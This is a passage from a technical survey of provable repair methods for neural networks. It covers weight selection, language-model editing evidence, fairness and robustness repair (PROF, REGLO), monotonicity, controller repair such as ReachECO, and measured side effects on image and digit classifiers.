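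A poor choice of weights can make the method incomplete, though. Suppose the example must also give an output of at least 1 at x = 1. If only the output weight of h₁ may change, this requirement rules out lowering it, so the program has no solution. If the output weight of h₂ may change instead, lowering it from 3 to 2 solves the program. Gradient loss and BIRDNN's score would both have ranked h₁ first. A tool can add the next-ranked weights whenever the program fails. Once S includes the whole layer, the method is again complete for changes to that layer.

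Within one layer, a linear program can also choose which weights to change. Minimizing the L₁ norm of the weight changes tends to alter few weights, as in Goldberger and colleagues' watermark example, and there is always an optimal solution that changes no more weights than there are constraints. Scores are therefore most useful for choosing a layer or for shrinking a linear program that is too large to fit in memory.

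### Evidence from language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between localization and repair in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, which resembles CARE's interventions. A researcher gives a language model a prompt about a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and adds noise to the landmark's name so that the model gets the answer wrong. The researcher then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, that layer supposedly stores the fact.

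Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of a layer's tracing effect for a fact and how well editing that layer changed the fact. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Tracing helped predict success in one variant of the editing task, but even there it added little to what the choice of layer already predicted.

One reason, as the two-neuron example suggests, may be that causal tracing measures how much a component contributes under the current weights, while the effect of an edit depends on how the output responds when the weights change. In that example, h₂ contributes more to the output at x = 2, but the smallest change to an output weight that achieves the repair is at h₁.

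In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that optimized edits at randomly chosen locations in a language model could work as well as training the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component caused the behavior, including in CARE's and BIRDNN's repairs of ACAS Xu.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result for a different kind of localization, which distinguishes components that affect the answer from those that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components had fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the old fact into the model. Testing an edit only on the original prompt would miss this advantage.

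## Properties that compare several inputs

Some properties, such as monotonicity, compare the outputs for two or more inputs, so a single run of the network can't violate them. Two other examples are that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision, and that no small change to any input moves the output by more than ε. Neither property specifies the correct output for any input. Local robustness does, because it starts from an input whose label is known.

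### Joining a network to a copy of itself

Suppose a lender's network takes an applicant's income x, between 0 and 2, and sex a, coded as 0 or 1. It has one hidden neuron and computes

f(x, a) = vh + b, with h = ReLU(x − a), v = 1 and b = −0.5.

The network approves the loan if the score f is at least 0. At an income of 1, the scores are 0.5 for a = 0 and −0.5 for a = 1, so the decision depends on sex. The same happens at every income from 0.5 up to 1.5.

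Now put two copies of the network side by side, give one the input (x, 0) and the other (x, 1), and combine their scores:

s(x) = max(min(f(x, 0), f(x, 1)), −max(f(x, 0), f(x, 1))).

Apart from ties at zero, s is nonnegative exactly when the two decisions agree. At an income of 1, s is −0.5. The doubled network has a single input, x, and the fairness rule is now the ordinary specification s(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 2.

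This construction is called self-composition. Boetius and Leue's general form combines a small network that generates the inputs to compare, one copy of the original network for each input, and a small network that computes s. ReLU neurons can compute minima and maxima exactly, so a verifier that accepts such graphs can check the combined network. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same idea for fairness and calls the doubled network a product network. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity orders the two values of one input but lets all the other inputs differ, so a network could satisfy it only if its output did not depend on those other inputs. A correct generator gives both copies the same values for the other inputs.

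Verifying a doubled network is harder than verifying the original, partly because separate bounds on the two copies don't capture how closely their outputs are related. Specialized verifiers therefore also bound the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split the problem into cases by the sign of these differences. Their tool and the bounding method it builds on together solved 319 of 817 global robustness problems on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits of seven minutes to two hours. For the image classifiers, "global" meant a box of at most 12/256 per pixel around one image.

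### Repairing both copies at once

A repair has to give the two copies the same weights. An ordinary repair tool, run on the doubled lending network, could raise the bias to 0 in only the second copy. The copies would then approve both applicants with an income of 1, but the lender would have two different networks and would have to use the applicant's sex to choose between them.

Shared weights preserve only part of the linear structure that single-layer repair relies on. At an income of 1, the two scores are v + b and b. The weights (v, b) = (1, 0) approve both applicants, and (0.4, −0.5) reject both. Their midpoint, (0.7, −0.25), gives scores of 0.45 and −0.25, so the decisions differ again. The set of acceptable weights is therefore not convex, so no single linear program can describe it. With n pairs of applicants, each pair can be approved or rejected together, which gives up to 2ⁿ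 combinations.

A limit on the difference between scores is easier to handle. In a decoupled network, which fixes every neuron's on/off state, a change Δ to one value layer gives

N′(x) − N′(x′) = N(x) − N(x′) + (J_x − J_x′)Δ.

This is linear in Δ, so a linear program can still repair a finite list of input pairs. But over a region, both inputs vary, and each linear region of the doubled network combines two linear regions of the original. One two-dimensional slice of an ACAS Xu network's input space had nearly 31,000 linear regions, which form up to 950 million pairs in four dimensions.

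### PROF: the same decision for similar people

PROF, a fairness repair method by Ma and colleagues, avoids the second copy by imposing the rule only within sets S(x). Each set contains the inputs that differ from a listed person x only in sensitive attributes, though a relaxed version also allows small differences in other attributes. Everyone in S(x) gets the same decision if the score is nonnegative throughout the set or negative throughout it. Each of these two conditions is an ordinary region specification, and a solver can choose between them with one yes-or-no variable per person.

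For each S(x), PROF first uses bound propagation to compute a box that contains the values of the last hidden layer. It then takes 200 steps of gradient descent on all the layers except the last to shrink these boxes. A second loss term, computed on at most 500 training examples, preserves accuracy. If a box shrank to a point, everyone in S(x) would get the same score. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, so PROF then computes the smallest L₁ change to the output layer that makes the decisions agree.

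The difficulty in this second step is that unknown weights multiply features that vary over S(x). PREPARED's solution, separate limits on each feature, also works here but can force needlessly large changes. In Ma and colleagues' example, the sensitive attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, x₂ runs from −1 to 1, and the score is

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

The score is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1). Each neuron can reach 14, so the box includes scores as low as −1.8, although h₁ and h₂ can't both be 14 because their sum never exceeds 16. Making the score nonnegative on the whole box takes a total weight change of 0.129.

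PROF instead keeps a sloping upper bound on each neuron in terms of x₁ and x₂. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4 ≤ 19.6. The repair then requires a change of 0.098. An exact description of the features would reduce it further, to 0.075. PROF uses linear programming duality, as REASSURE does, to turn the sloping bounds into linear constraints on the weights.

### What PROF proves and what it measures

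Any solution of PROF's program guarantees consistent decisions within S(x) for every person x on the list. Ma and colleagues tested PROF on four datasets, one each on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with 100 people on each list. The table shows the share of inputs for which changing a sensitive attribute changes the decision, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

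| Inputs | Before | After | Relative drop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people on the list | 9.22% | 0% | 100% | Proof |
| Full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% | Count |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% | Sample |

The paper's abstract presents the last two drops as generalization of "up to 95.93%" on the full datasets and 93.16% on "the entire input space". The second figure was measured on a random sample, so it doesn't prove anything about the entire input space. Neither figure is the share of inputs that the network treats fairly, which is above 99 percent in both cases. Both figures are averages, despite the words "up to". For race in the income dataset, the drop was 64 percent on the full data and 43 percent on the random inputs.

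Tools that search for unfair decisions found more of them than random sampling would suggest. On average, the four tools found between 5 and 16 percent as many in the repaired networks as in the originals. For race in the income dataset, one tool still found 74 percent as many.

PROF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. The proof covers only whether decisions agree, so a network that gives everyone the same decision would pass. This may have happened on the credit data. Both repaired credit networks had an accuracy of 69.67 percent, and no test found an unfair decision in either. In that dataset, 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about 70 percent accurate.

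### REGLO: limiting how fast the output changes

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *REGLO*, repair violations of global robustness over a region X:

‖f(x) − f(x + Δx)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every permitted change Δx.

If Δx may alter only sensitive attributes, this becomes a fairness rule about scores instead of decisions.

REGLO searches for points where the network's slope is steep, rather than for pairs of inputs. If the output changes by more than ε over a distance of at most δ, the slope must exceed ε/δ somewhere between the two inputs. A slope above ε/δ does not always imply such a change, because the steep stretch may be too short. In a ReLU network the slope is constant on each linear region, so a mixed-integer program can find the steepest region, exclude it, and repeat until no remaining region has a slope above ε/δ.

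The repair changes only the output weights θ. The output bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so the difference is θΔz, where Δz is the difference between the features of the two inputs. A verifier for doubled networks supplies linear bounds on Δz, and REGLO solves

minimize ‖Δθ‖ subject to ‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz within the bounds.

This problem is convex, and for the L₁ and L∞ norms it is a linear program. Repairing an earlier layer would make the problem non-convex, because the constraint would then include the later layers.

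In the lending network, changing a alters h by at most 1, so the scores differ by at most v. For ε = 0.2, the smallest repair lowers v to 0.2. The highest possible score is then 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the network rejects everyone. A solution always exists because setting all the output weights to zero makes the output constant. Completeness is therefore little evidence here that the repaired network is useful.

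Changing θ can make other regions steep, so REGLO repeats the search after each repair. Fu and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this process ends and the final network satisfies the property. The proof appears to have a gap, because REGLO only constrains pairs that start in a steep linear region, and a violating pair can start and end outside it. For example, let ε = δ = 1, and suppose the output rises by 0.2 from x = 0 to 0.4, by 0.8 from 0.4 to 0.5, by 0.2 from 0.5 to 0.9, and is constant elsewhere. Only the middle region is steep, and the outputs of any pair with an endpoint in it differ by at most 1, but the outputs at 0 and 0.9 differ by 1.2. Extending each repaired region by δ in every direction would close the gap.

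In experiments on credit data, Fu and colleagues sampled steep points and repaired 30 small areas, so the guarantee covers only those areas. The specification allowed a change in an applicant's age to move the score by at most 0.01. The repair reduced the verifier's upper bound on this movement from 12.5 to 0.29, and the largest movement found by an attack from 1.31 to 0.028. Accuracy fell by only one point. This is a large improvement, but 0.028 is still above 0.01, so the repaired network violates the specification, even though the share of violating pairs rounds to 0.0 percent in the paper.

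The results were stronger on three security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, where Fu and colleagues report that the repaired networks satisfied the whole property. For detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining, REGLO took 3 seconds, while a competing method that verifies the classifier during training took 139 minutes and reached almost the same accuracy.

### Monotonicity

A credit score should not fall when income rises and everything else stays the same. A ReLU network has this property, called monotonicity, exactly when its slope with respect to income is nonnegative in every linear region, so one can again check single points instead of pairs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) proves or refutes monotonicity for an ordinary trained network by solving an optimization problem. ProGrad, Tao and Thakur's method for editing gradients, could in principle impose a nonnegative slope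 at chosen points.

One can correct a network's predictions instead of changing its weights. For example, returning the highest score that the network gives at the applicant's income or any lower income ensures that the score never falls as income rises. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents an algorithm that guarantees monotonic predictions from any ReLU network, and also uses counterexamples as extra training data. It reports little or no loss of accuracy and a few seconds of computation.

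### Guarantees by construction

Repair is the wrong tool when a simple change to the architecture guarantees the property for every input. The lender can satisfy the original fairness rule by giving the network a = 0 for every applicant. Two people who differ only in sex then produce identical inputs, so the lender needs no solver or list of people. Accuracy may fall, but the lender can measure any loss before choosing a more complicated repair. Boetius and Leue note that withholding sensitive attributes trivially satisfies this kind of fairness but is insufficient in practice. Other inputs, such as occupation, can still reveal a person's sex. PROF's guarantee has the same weakness, because it compares only people whose other attributes are identical or nearly identical.

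If the sensitive attribute must remain an input, one can build the guarantee into training. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a method that provably maintains individual fairness throughout training, and reports that the method is much more efficient than certified training.

A network is monotone if all its weights are nonnegative and its activation function never decreases, because no neuron's output can then fall when an input rises. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) studies how much this restriction limits what networks can compute. With ReLU neurons, such a network can compute only convex functions, so it can't represent a score that rises with income and then levels off.

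*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) removes this limit with networks that take maxima of nonnegatively weighted sums, pass them through monotone subnetworks, and return the minimum of the results. Maxima and minima preserve monotonicity, and the paper proves that these networks can approximate monotone functions in general. This weakens the objection in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that designs with built-in guarantees greatly restrict the functions a network can learn. Someone building a new network therefore has little reason to train an ordinary one and repair its monotonicity afterwards.

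Repair is more useful when nobody can retrain the network, or when the property should hold only in parts of the input space. An example of the second case is Ma and colleagues' relaxed fairness rule for the income data, which treats people as similar even if their weekly working hours differ by one. Like a rule that every close pair of inputs must get the same label, it would be too strong over the whole input space, because the decision could not depend on working hours at all. PROF imposes the rule only around the people on its list, so the network can still use working hours elsewhere.

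## Controllers whose errors unfold over time

A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Whether an action is acceptable therefore often depends on what the controller does afterward, whereas a classifier's specification can list the outputs allowed on each input. A repair also changes which states the system visits, so the set of inputs to check changes during the repair.

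*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed. Every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses an acceleration of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and unrealistic for a car. Suppose the gap is 14 meters and closing at 50 m/s. Full braking takes 50²/(2 × 100) = 12.5 meters, which leaves 1.5 meters. If the controller coasts for one step instead, the gap shrinks to 9 meters, but full braking still takes 12.5. Braking fully from then on, the car closes the gap to 4.5 meters, then 1 meter, and collides during the third braking step. The coasting step made the collision unavoidable three steps before it happened.

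### Reachable sets and losing sets

To prove that a controller is safe, a verifier tracks sets of states through the closed loop of controller and system. For a set S and an action a, Post(S, a) contains the states at the end of one control step, and Tube(S, a) contains every state the system passes through during the step. The verifier starts from the set of initial states, applies the controller's actions, and repeats this for each new set. The union of the tubes is the reachable set.

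Verifiers usually can't compute the exact set of states the system can reach, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains all of those states. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set U, the controller is safe for the number of steps covered. If it does overlap, the controller may be unsafe or the approximation may be too loose. When the states after one more step all lie inside the previous step's set, all later states do too, so a safety proof for the steps covered holds for all time.

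The losing set contains the states from which no sequence of allowed actions can avoid U. In the car example, these are the approaching states whose gap is at most v²/200, where v is the closing speed. If we know the losing set, repair becomes a single-step problem, because the controller only has to avoid entering it. Most systems have no such simple formula, and exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

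### Constraints on a single step

Some safety rules restrict the controller's output directly and need no prediction. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, repaired a network that sets the ankle angle of a powered lower-leg prosthesis. One rule kept the angle between −14 and 24 degrees, and another limited how far it could change from one time step to the next. The second rule involves two time steps, but the researchers gave the network its last ten outputs as extra inputs, which turned the rule into an ordinary constraint on one run of the network.

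Their method changes one layer by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program that minimizes the squared training error plus the largest weight change. The program has a binary variable for the state of each affected ReLU on each sample. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), which presents an earlier version, notes that such programs are hard to solve for robots with many inputs.

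Majd and colleagues used 150 samples per repair and tested three kinds of constraint on 2,000 other samples. The repairs corrected 93 to 99 percent of the violations in the test data, compared with 72 to 97 percent for fine-tuning. They took two to eight minutes on average. For a network with 256 neurons per layer, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours and kept the best solution it had found. A volunteer walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, and the repaired controllers stayed within the limits on angle and rate.

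The proof covers only the samples in the program. Repeating the repair with a sound verifier extends the proof to the whole input set if the loop ends. Even then, the proof is about the commanded angle and does not show that the wearer stays balanced, which depends on how the leg and body move over many steps.

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) includes the system's motion, but it corrects a single known counterexample by looking one step ahead. It uses a two-level lattice network, which computes a list of affine functions, each with its own weights, then takes minima over selected groups of them and returns the largest minimum. One convex program corrects the function that is active at the counterexample, and another adjusts the other functions so that the corrected one stays active there. To protect a starting region that was already safe, the method bounds how far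 the system can travel in T steps and keeps that distance below the distance to the unsafe set.

The example is a simulated car that moves at 0.3 m/s and is one millimeter from a forbidden zone. The repair took about 8 seconds, but the printed weights make the car turn at almost 10 radians per second, which is more than one and a half full rotations per second. A real car could not do this, so the correction needed to come earlier. The guarantee for the protected region covers seven steps of 0.01 seconds. The car moves only about 2 centimeters in that time, and the region is more than 3 meters from the forbidden zone, so any controller would satisfy the guarantee.

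### Fine-tuning on corrected trajectories

Another approach trains the controller on whole trajectories. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair the network with a safety controller that predicts the next few steps and takes over when the network's action would make a violation unavoidable. They fine-tune the network on the resulting safe trajectories until the safety controller no longer intervenes.

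Copying these interventions can make the network perform worse. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss in performance, and the bound can grow with the square of the trajectory's length when interventions are frequent. They therefore optimize the safe trajectories to stay close to the original network's behavior, then train the network on them. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation of a weak car climbing out of a valley, they required the car to reach the top at a speed of at most 0.02. The original network broke this rule and took 83.8 steps on average to reach the top. The network took 89.3 steps after simple fine-tuning and 84.9 after training on the optimized trajectories.

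Zhou and colleagues claim only that the repaired network is safe with high probability. Each round of the Mountain Car experiment used 20 trajectories. If the safety controller doesn't intervene in 20 independent trajectories, that gives 95 percent confidence only that it would intervene in fewer than about 14 percent of trajectories. Keeping the safety controller in place gives stronger protection, but the controller may have to solve an optimization problem at every step.

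*AutoRepair* (2023) also retrains on sampled runs and measures the share of test runs that are safe. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) adds penalties for predicted violations to the training loss. The penalties allow changes to more than one layer but do not guarantee that the constraint holds.

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divide the initial states into regions and use a verifier to find those from which every trajectory provably succeeds. They then repair the failing regions one at a time, changing the weights by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse candidates. A barrier term in the search protects the regions already verified, and the verifier checks the final controller again.

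The method repaired 81.4 percent of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5 percent for Mountain Car, and the regions that passed verification before the repair passed it again afterward. Lu and colleagues count a region as repaired when all sampled starting states in it succeed, because their verifier sometimes fails to prove that a correct region is correct. The two percentages may therefore include regions that were not proved correct.

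### ReachECO

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed safety proof to decide where to change the controller. The controller must divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent but run as logic circuits. The circuit compares each input with a list of thresholds, passes the resulting bits through small lookup tables, and counts the 1s they output to obtain an action. The thresholds form the borders of the policy cells.

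ReachECO first computes the reachable set forward in time as a collection of boxes. After each step, it splits the new boxes along the borders of the policy cells, so each box lies in one cell and the controller's action on it is known exactly. A box fails if its tube touches the unsafe set or its next states touch the known part of the losing set. This known part may initially contain only U.

For a failing box B₀, the method searches for other actions that keep the system safe for h steps, starting with h = 1. The condition is:

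there is a safe a₀ for B₀, such that for every next box B₁ there is a safe a₁, and so on for h steps.

If the search fails, ReachECO goes back to the box one step earlier and increases h by one.

Suppose the controller in the car example always coasts and each box is a single state. The gap shrinks from 14 to 9 to 4 meters, and the next step ends in a collision. Even full braking fails at 4 meters, so ReachECO goes back to 9 meters and searches for two safe steps. Full braking is safe for both, leaving gaps of 4.5 and 1 meter, so ReachECO adopts this repair. When the forward computation resumes, the collision occurs one step later. Now the search fails at 1, 4.5 and 9 meters, so it returns to 14 meters, where full braking is safe for the required four steps. If every allowed action from a box leads into the known losing set, ReachECO adds that box to the set, and later searches can stop there.

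Each successful search produces a constraint that records all the safe alternatives found. Two constraints may require different actions in the same policy cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies every constraint, preferring actions close to the original ones. If no such assignment exists, ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints to earlier steps, where another action may keep the system out of the cell where they conflict. Constraints at the initial step can't move further back, so if they conflict, the method returns "unknown". After a successful repair, ReachECO recomputes the reachable set from the earliest affected step.

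Finally, ReachECO adds a patch to the circuit. The patch uses the threshold bits to detect whether the state is in a repaired cell. If it is, the patch adds a stored correction to the output; otherwise it adds zero. The controller's output is therefore unchanged outside the repaired cells, without the transition strip that REASSURE's patches need in a ReLU network.

### The theorems and their assumptions

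If ReachECO returns a controller with a proof for H steps, the soundness theorem guarantees that no trajectory from the initial set enters U during those steps. If the reachable set stops growing, H is infinite. The theorem assumes that the computed Post and Tube sets contain all possible motion under the system model. In tasks with a goal, the proof covers each trajectory only until it safely reaches the goal.

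The termination theorem requires finitely many initial boxes, policy cells, allowed actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair when one exists. Under these assumptions, ReachECO ends with either a certified controller or "unknown", mainly because each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed and there are only finitely many controllers.

ReachECO's completeness is relative to the cells, the actions searched and the over-approximation. It returns a certified repair if some controller with the same policy cells passes the T-step check from every initial box, using the final losing set, and the search tries that controller's action at every relevant box. Trying every action would ensure the second condition, but Kresse and colleagues call such a search "largely aspirational". A controller that is safe but fails the check because the over-approximation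 is too loose does not meet the first condition. The repair also may not be the smallest, since the solver accepts the best assignment it has found after 60 seconds.

These guarantees do not transfer to ordinary ReLU controllers. A ReLU network's action can vary within a box, and changing its weights usually affects other boxes too. The termination proof also needs a finite set of possible controllers, but ReLU weights can vary continuously. One could replace a ReLU controller with a table of fixed actions, but the proof would then apply only to the table.

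### Results on three benchmarks

The first benchmark is the car example, adaptive cruise control (ACC). Before repair, the five controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained crashed in 12 to 33 percent of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares methods for initial gaps of up to 100 meters.

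| Method | Controller | Losing set given | Certified | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Finite cells | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| ReachECO | Finite cells | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning and verifier | Finite cells | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning and verifier | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE | ReLU | Yes | No | 88 s | 1.2% |
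| Training with a safety reward | ReLU | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Fine-tuning can therefore produce certified controllers, including ReLU ones, when the losing set is known. The controller repaired by REASSURE has no certificate because the verifier did not support its patched architecture, so the missing certificate does not show that the repair was unsafe.

In the 19-second runs, ReachECO received only the unsafe set, but full braking was the only alternative action it tried, so the setup already provided much of the answer. Searching over 11 actions was infeasible at this distance because the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With gaps of up to 30 meters, the 11-action search took 163 seconds on average, or 29 seconds when ReachECO learned the losing set as it went.

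In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point while obeying a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer. The proof had to follow the system for more than 850 one-second steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers, in 15, 23 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third was originally safe in only 75.9 percent of sampled runs from the initial region. ReachECO changed just 3,309 of its roughly 690 million cells, but the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit.

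Car2D requires a car to steer past two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the repaired controller in 42 seconds. Most searches looked only one step ahead, but seven had to look three steps ahead. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells. The original controller may have had rare failures there that sampling missed, or the verifier's over-approximation may have included impossible collisions.

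## What repair does to the rest of the network's behavior

ReachECO changes a controller's actions only in the cells it repairs. In an ordinary network, by contrast, changing a weight can change the output on any input. Most provable methods try to limit the damage by keeping the weight change small, and researchers then measure the remaining damage on test data. Wurm limits how many weights may change so that "the rest of the safety case survives". A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use.

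### Weight distance and behavioral distance

Neither the size of a weight change nor the number of weights changed determines how much a network's output changes. If f(x) = wx for x between 0 and 1,000, changing w by 0.01 changes the output by up to 10. If f(x) = w ReLU(x − 5) for x between 0 and 5, raising w from 1 to 100 has no effect, because ReLU(x − 5) is zero on the whole interval.

If repair changes each output-layer weight by at most δ, no output moves by more than δ times the sum of the values in the last hidden layer. With 500 active neurons that each output 2, a δ of 0.01 still allows an output to move by 10. If repair changes an earlier layer, the weights after it can amplify the change further.

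Liang and colleagues note that researchers define a minimal patch either by how far it moves the weights or by how much it changes the network's accuracy. Weight distance is easier to put into a linear program and remains common, as in the fairness repair by Ma and colleagues.

### Natural adversarial photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the side effects of repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. They reduced it to nine classes, which it classified with 93.6 percent accuracy. The faulty inputs were 752 natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. SqueezeNet classified 18.6 percent of them correctly, and it labeled a photograph of a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99 percent confidence.

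The experiment applied decoupled repair to each of ten layers in turn and compared it with two fine-tuning runs that used different batch sizes. Both methods corrected every photograph in the repair set. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points on about 500 ordinary validation images.

| Photographs | Repair, best layer | Repair, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
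|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

Each repair is the smallest sufficient change to its layer's value weights, including the repairs that lowered accuracy by 39 to 59 points. Keeping the change provably minimal therefore did very little to protect accuracy here. The choice of layer mattered far more, and repairs to later layers generally did less harm. When all 752 photographs were used, two layers had no repair and the solver ran out of time on a third.

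Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same validation images on which they report its drawdown, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new images. Each image counts for 0.2 points, so the difference between 1.1 and 3.6 is about a dozen images. The lead over fine-tuning, 4.6 to 8.5 points, is probably too large to come from this selection alone. For 752 photographs, repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, but finding it by trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. The fine-tuning runs took 1.4 and 2.6 hours.

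The cautious form of fine-tuning from the N₂,₉ experiment did not reduce accuracy on the validation images, but it got at most 28 percent of the repair set right.

### Foggy digits

The SqueezeNet experiment has no measure of generalization, because the photographs share no common feature. Sotoudeh and Thakur did measure it when they repaired a three-layer digit classifier with 88,010 parameters along lines from clear to foggy images. They measured drawdown on 10,000 clear digits and generalization on foggy versions of the same digits, where the network's accuracy started at 19.5 percent. Each cell gives the points lost on the clear digits, then the points gained on the foggy ones.

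| Lines | Repair of layer 2 | Repair of layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With 100 lines, repairing layer 3 raised accuracy on foggy digits to 65.5 percent and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate gained 60.0 points on foggy digits and lost only 3.2 on clear ones, and it beat layer 3 repair on both measures whenever 25 or more lines were used. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning generalized better but had higher drawdown, which is true in comparison with layer 2 but not with layer 3 at those sizes.

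However, fine-tuning on sampled points doesn't prove that the network is correct along the whole of each line, and it was very sensitive to its settings. At the higher learning rate, the run with 50 lines never corrected its samples and ended close to random guessing. The linear program has no learning rate, and with only ten lines its repair of layer 2 was better on both measures than either fine-tuning run. So provable repair seems most competitive when there are few examples and little data for tuning.

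The advice to repair later layers does not carry over from SqueezeNet to the digit classifier, where repairing layer 3, the last layer, did more harm than repairing layer 2. Fu and Li found the same on the collision-avoidance network HCAS, where decoupled repair of the last layer left accuracy at 70.5 percent, about 15 points lower than repair of the first hidden layer.

### REASSURE against decoupled repair and retraining

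A patch network should do better on such tests because it doesn't change the original weights. Fu and Li corrected up to 100 misclassified digits in a classifier with 98.0 percent accuracy. They measured accuracy and the average change in the outputs, where the largest possible change is 1. They computed this average separately for the training and test images and for random points near the repaired digits. These are the results for 100 digits, with decoupled repair applied to the first hidden layer.

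| Method | Test accuracy | Change over the data | Change near repaired digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 99.0% | 0.0011 | 0.254 |
| Retraining | 99.0% | 0.0084 | 0.848 |
| Decoupled repair | 96.1% | 0.0916 | 0.512 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 0.2383 | 0.797 |

The 100 repaired digits came from the test set of 10,000, so correcting them raises test accuracy by exactly one percentage point. REASSURE gained exactly that point, so its accuracy on the other digits had no net change. The decoupled network's 96.1 percent also includes that point, so it lost about 2.9 points on the other digits. REASSURE's average change of 0.0011 could also come entirely from the repaired digits, which are 100 of the 70,000 images and can contribute up to 0.0014. Retraining matched REASSURE's accuracy but needs the original training data.

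The contrast was larger for the watermarks that Goldberger and colleagues had removed by exact search. Removing five watermarks with that search lowered accuracy from 96.8 to 57.1 percent, and removing 25 lowered it to 6.7 percent. REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8 percent.

On the photograph classifier AlexNet, Fu and Li placed the patches at a hidden layer. Repairing the network on 50 photographs lowered its accuracy from 83.1 to 81.3 percent. Accuracy fell to 68.9 percent with decoupled repair of the last layer and to 66.9 percent with fine-tuning. Retraining kept accuracy at 82.1 percent but corrected only 96 percent of the 50 photographs. The SqueezeNet results suggest that accuracy after decoupled repair could have been much higher or lower if a different layer had been repaired.

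After REASSURE repaired AlexNet on 20 photographs, the network's outputs on the validation images changed by an average of only 0.0012, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Outputs on the images that lost their correct label can have changed by no more than about 0.07 on average, so the network must have been close to a tie on most of them before the repair.

In the HCAS test, Fu and Li also checked 79 linear regions that satisfied a mirror-image property, with the intruder on the right instead of the left. REASSURE's patches are far from these regions and caused no violations in them, while decoupled repair of the last layer caused violations in 66 percent. REASSURE did much worse in Chi and colleagues' test on ACAS Xu, so measured locality seems to depend heavily on which inputs the researchers sample.

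### Why corrections and damage spread together

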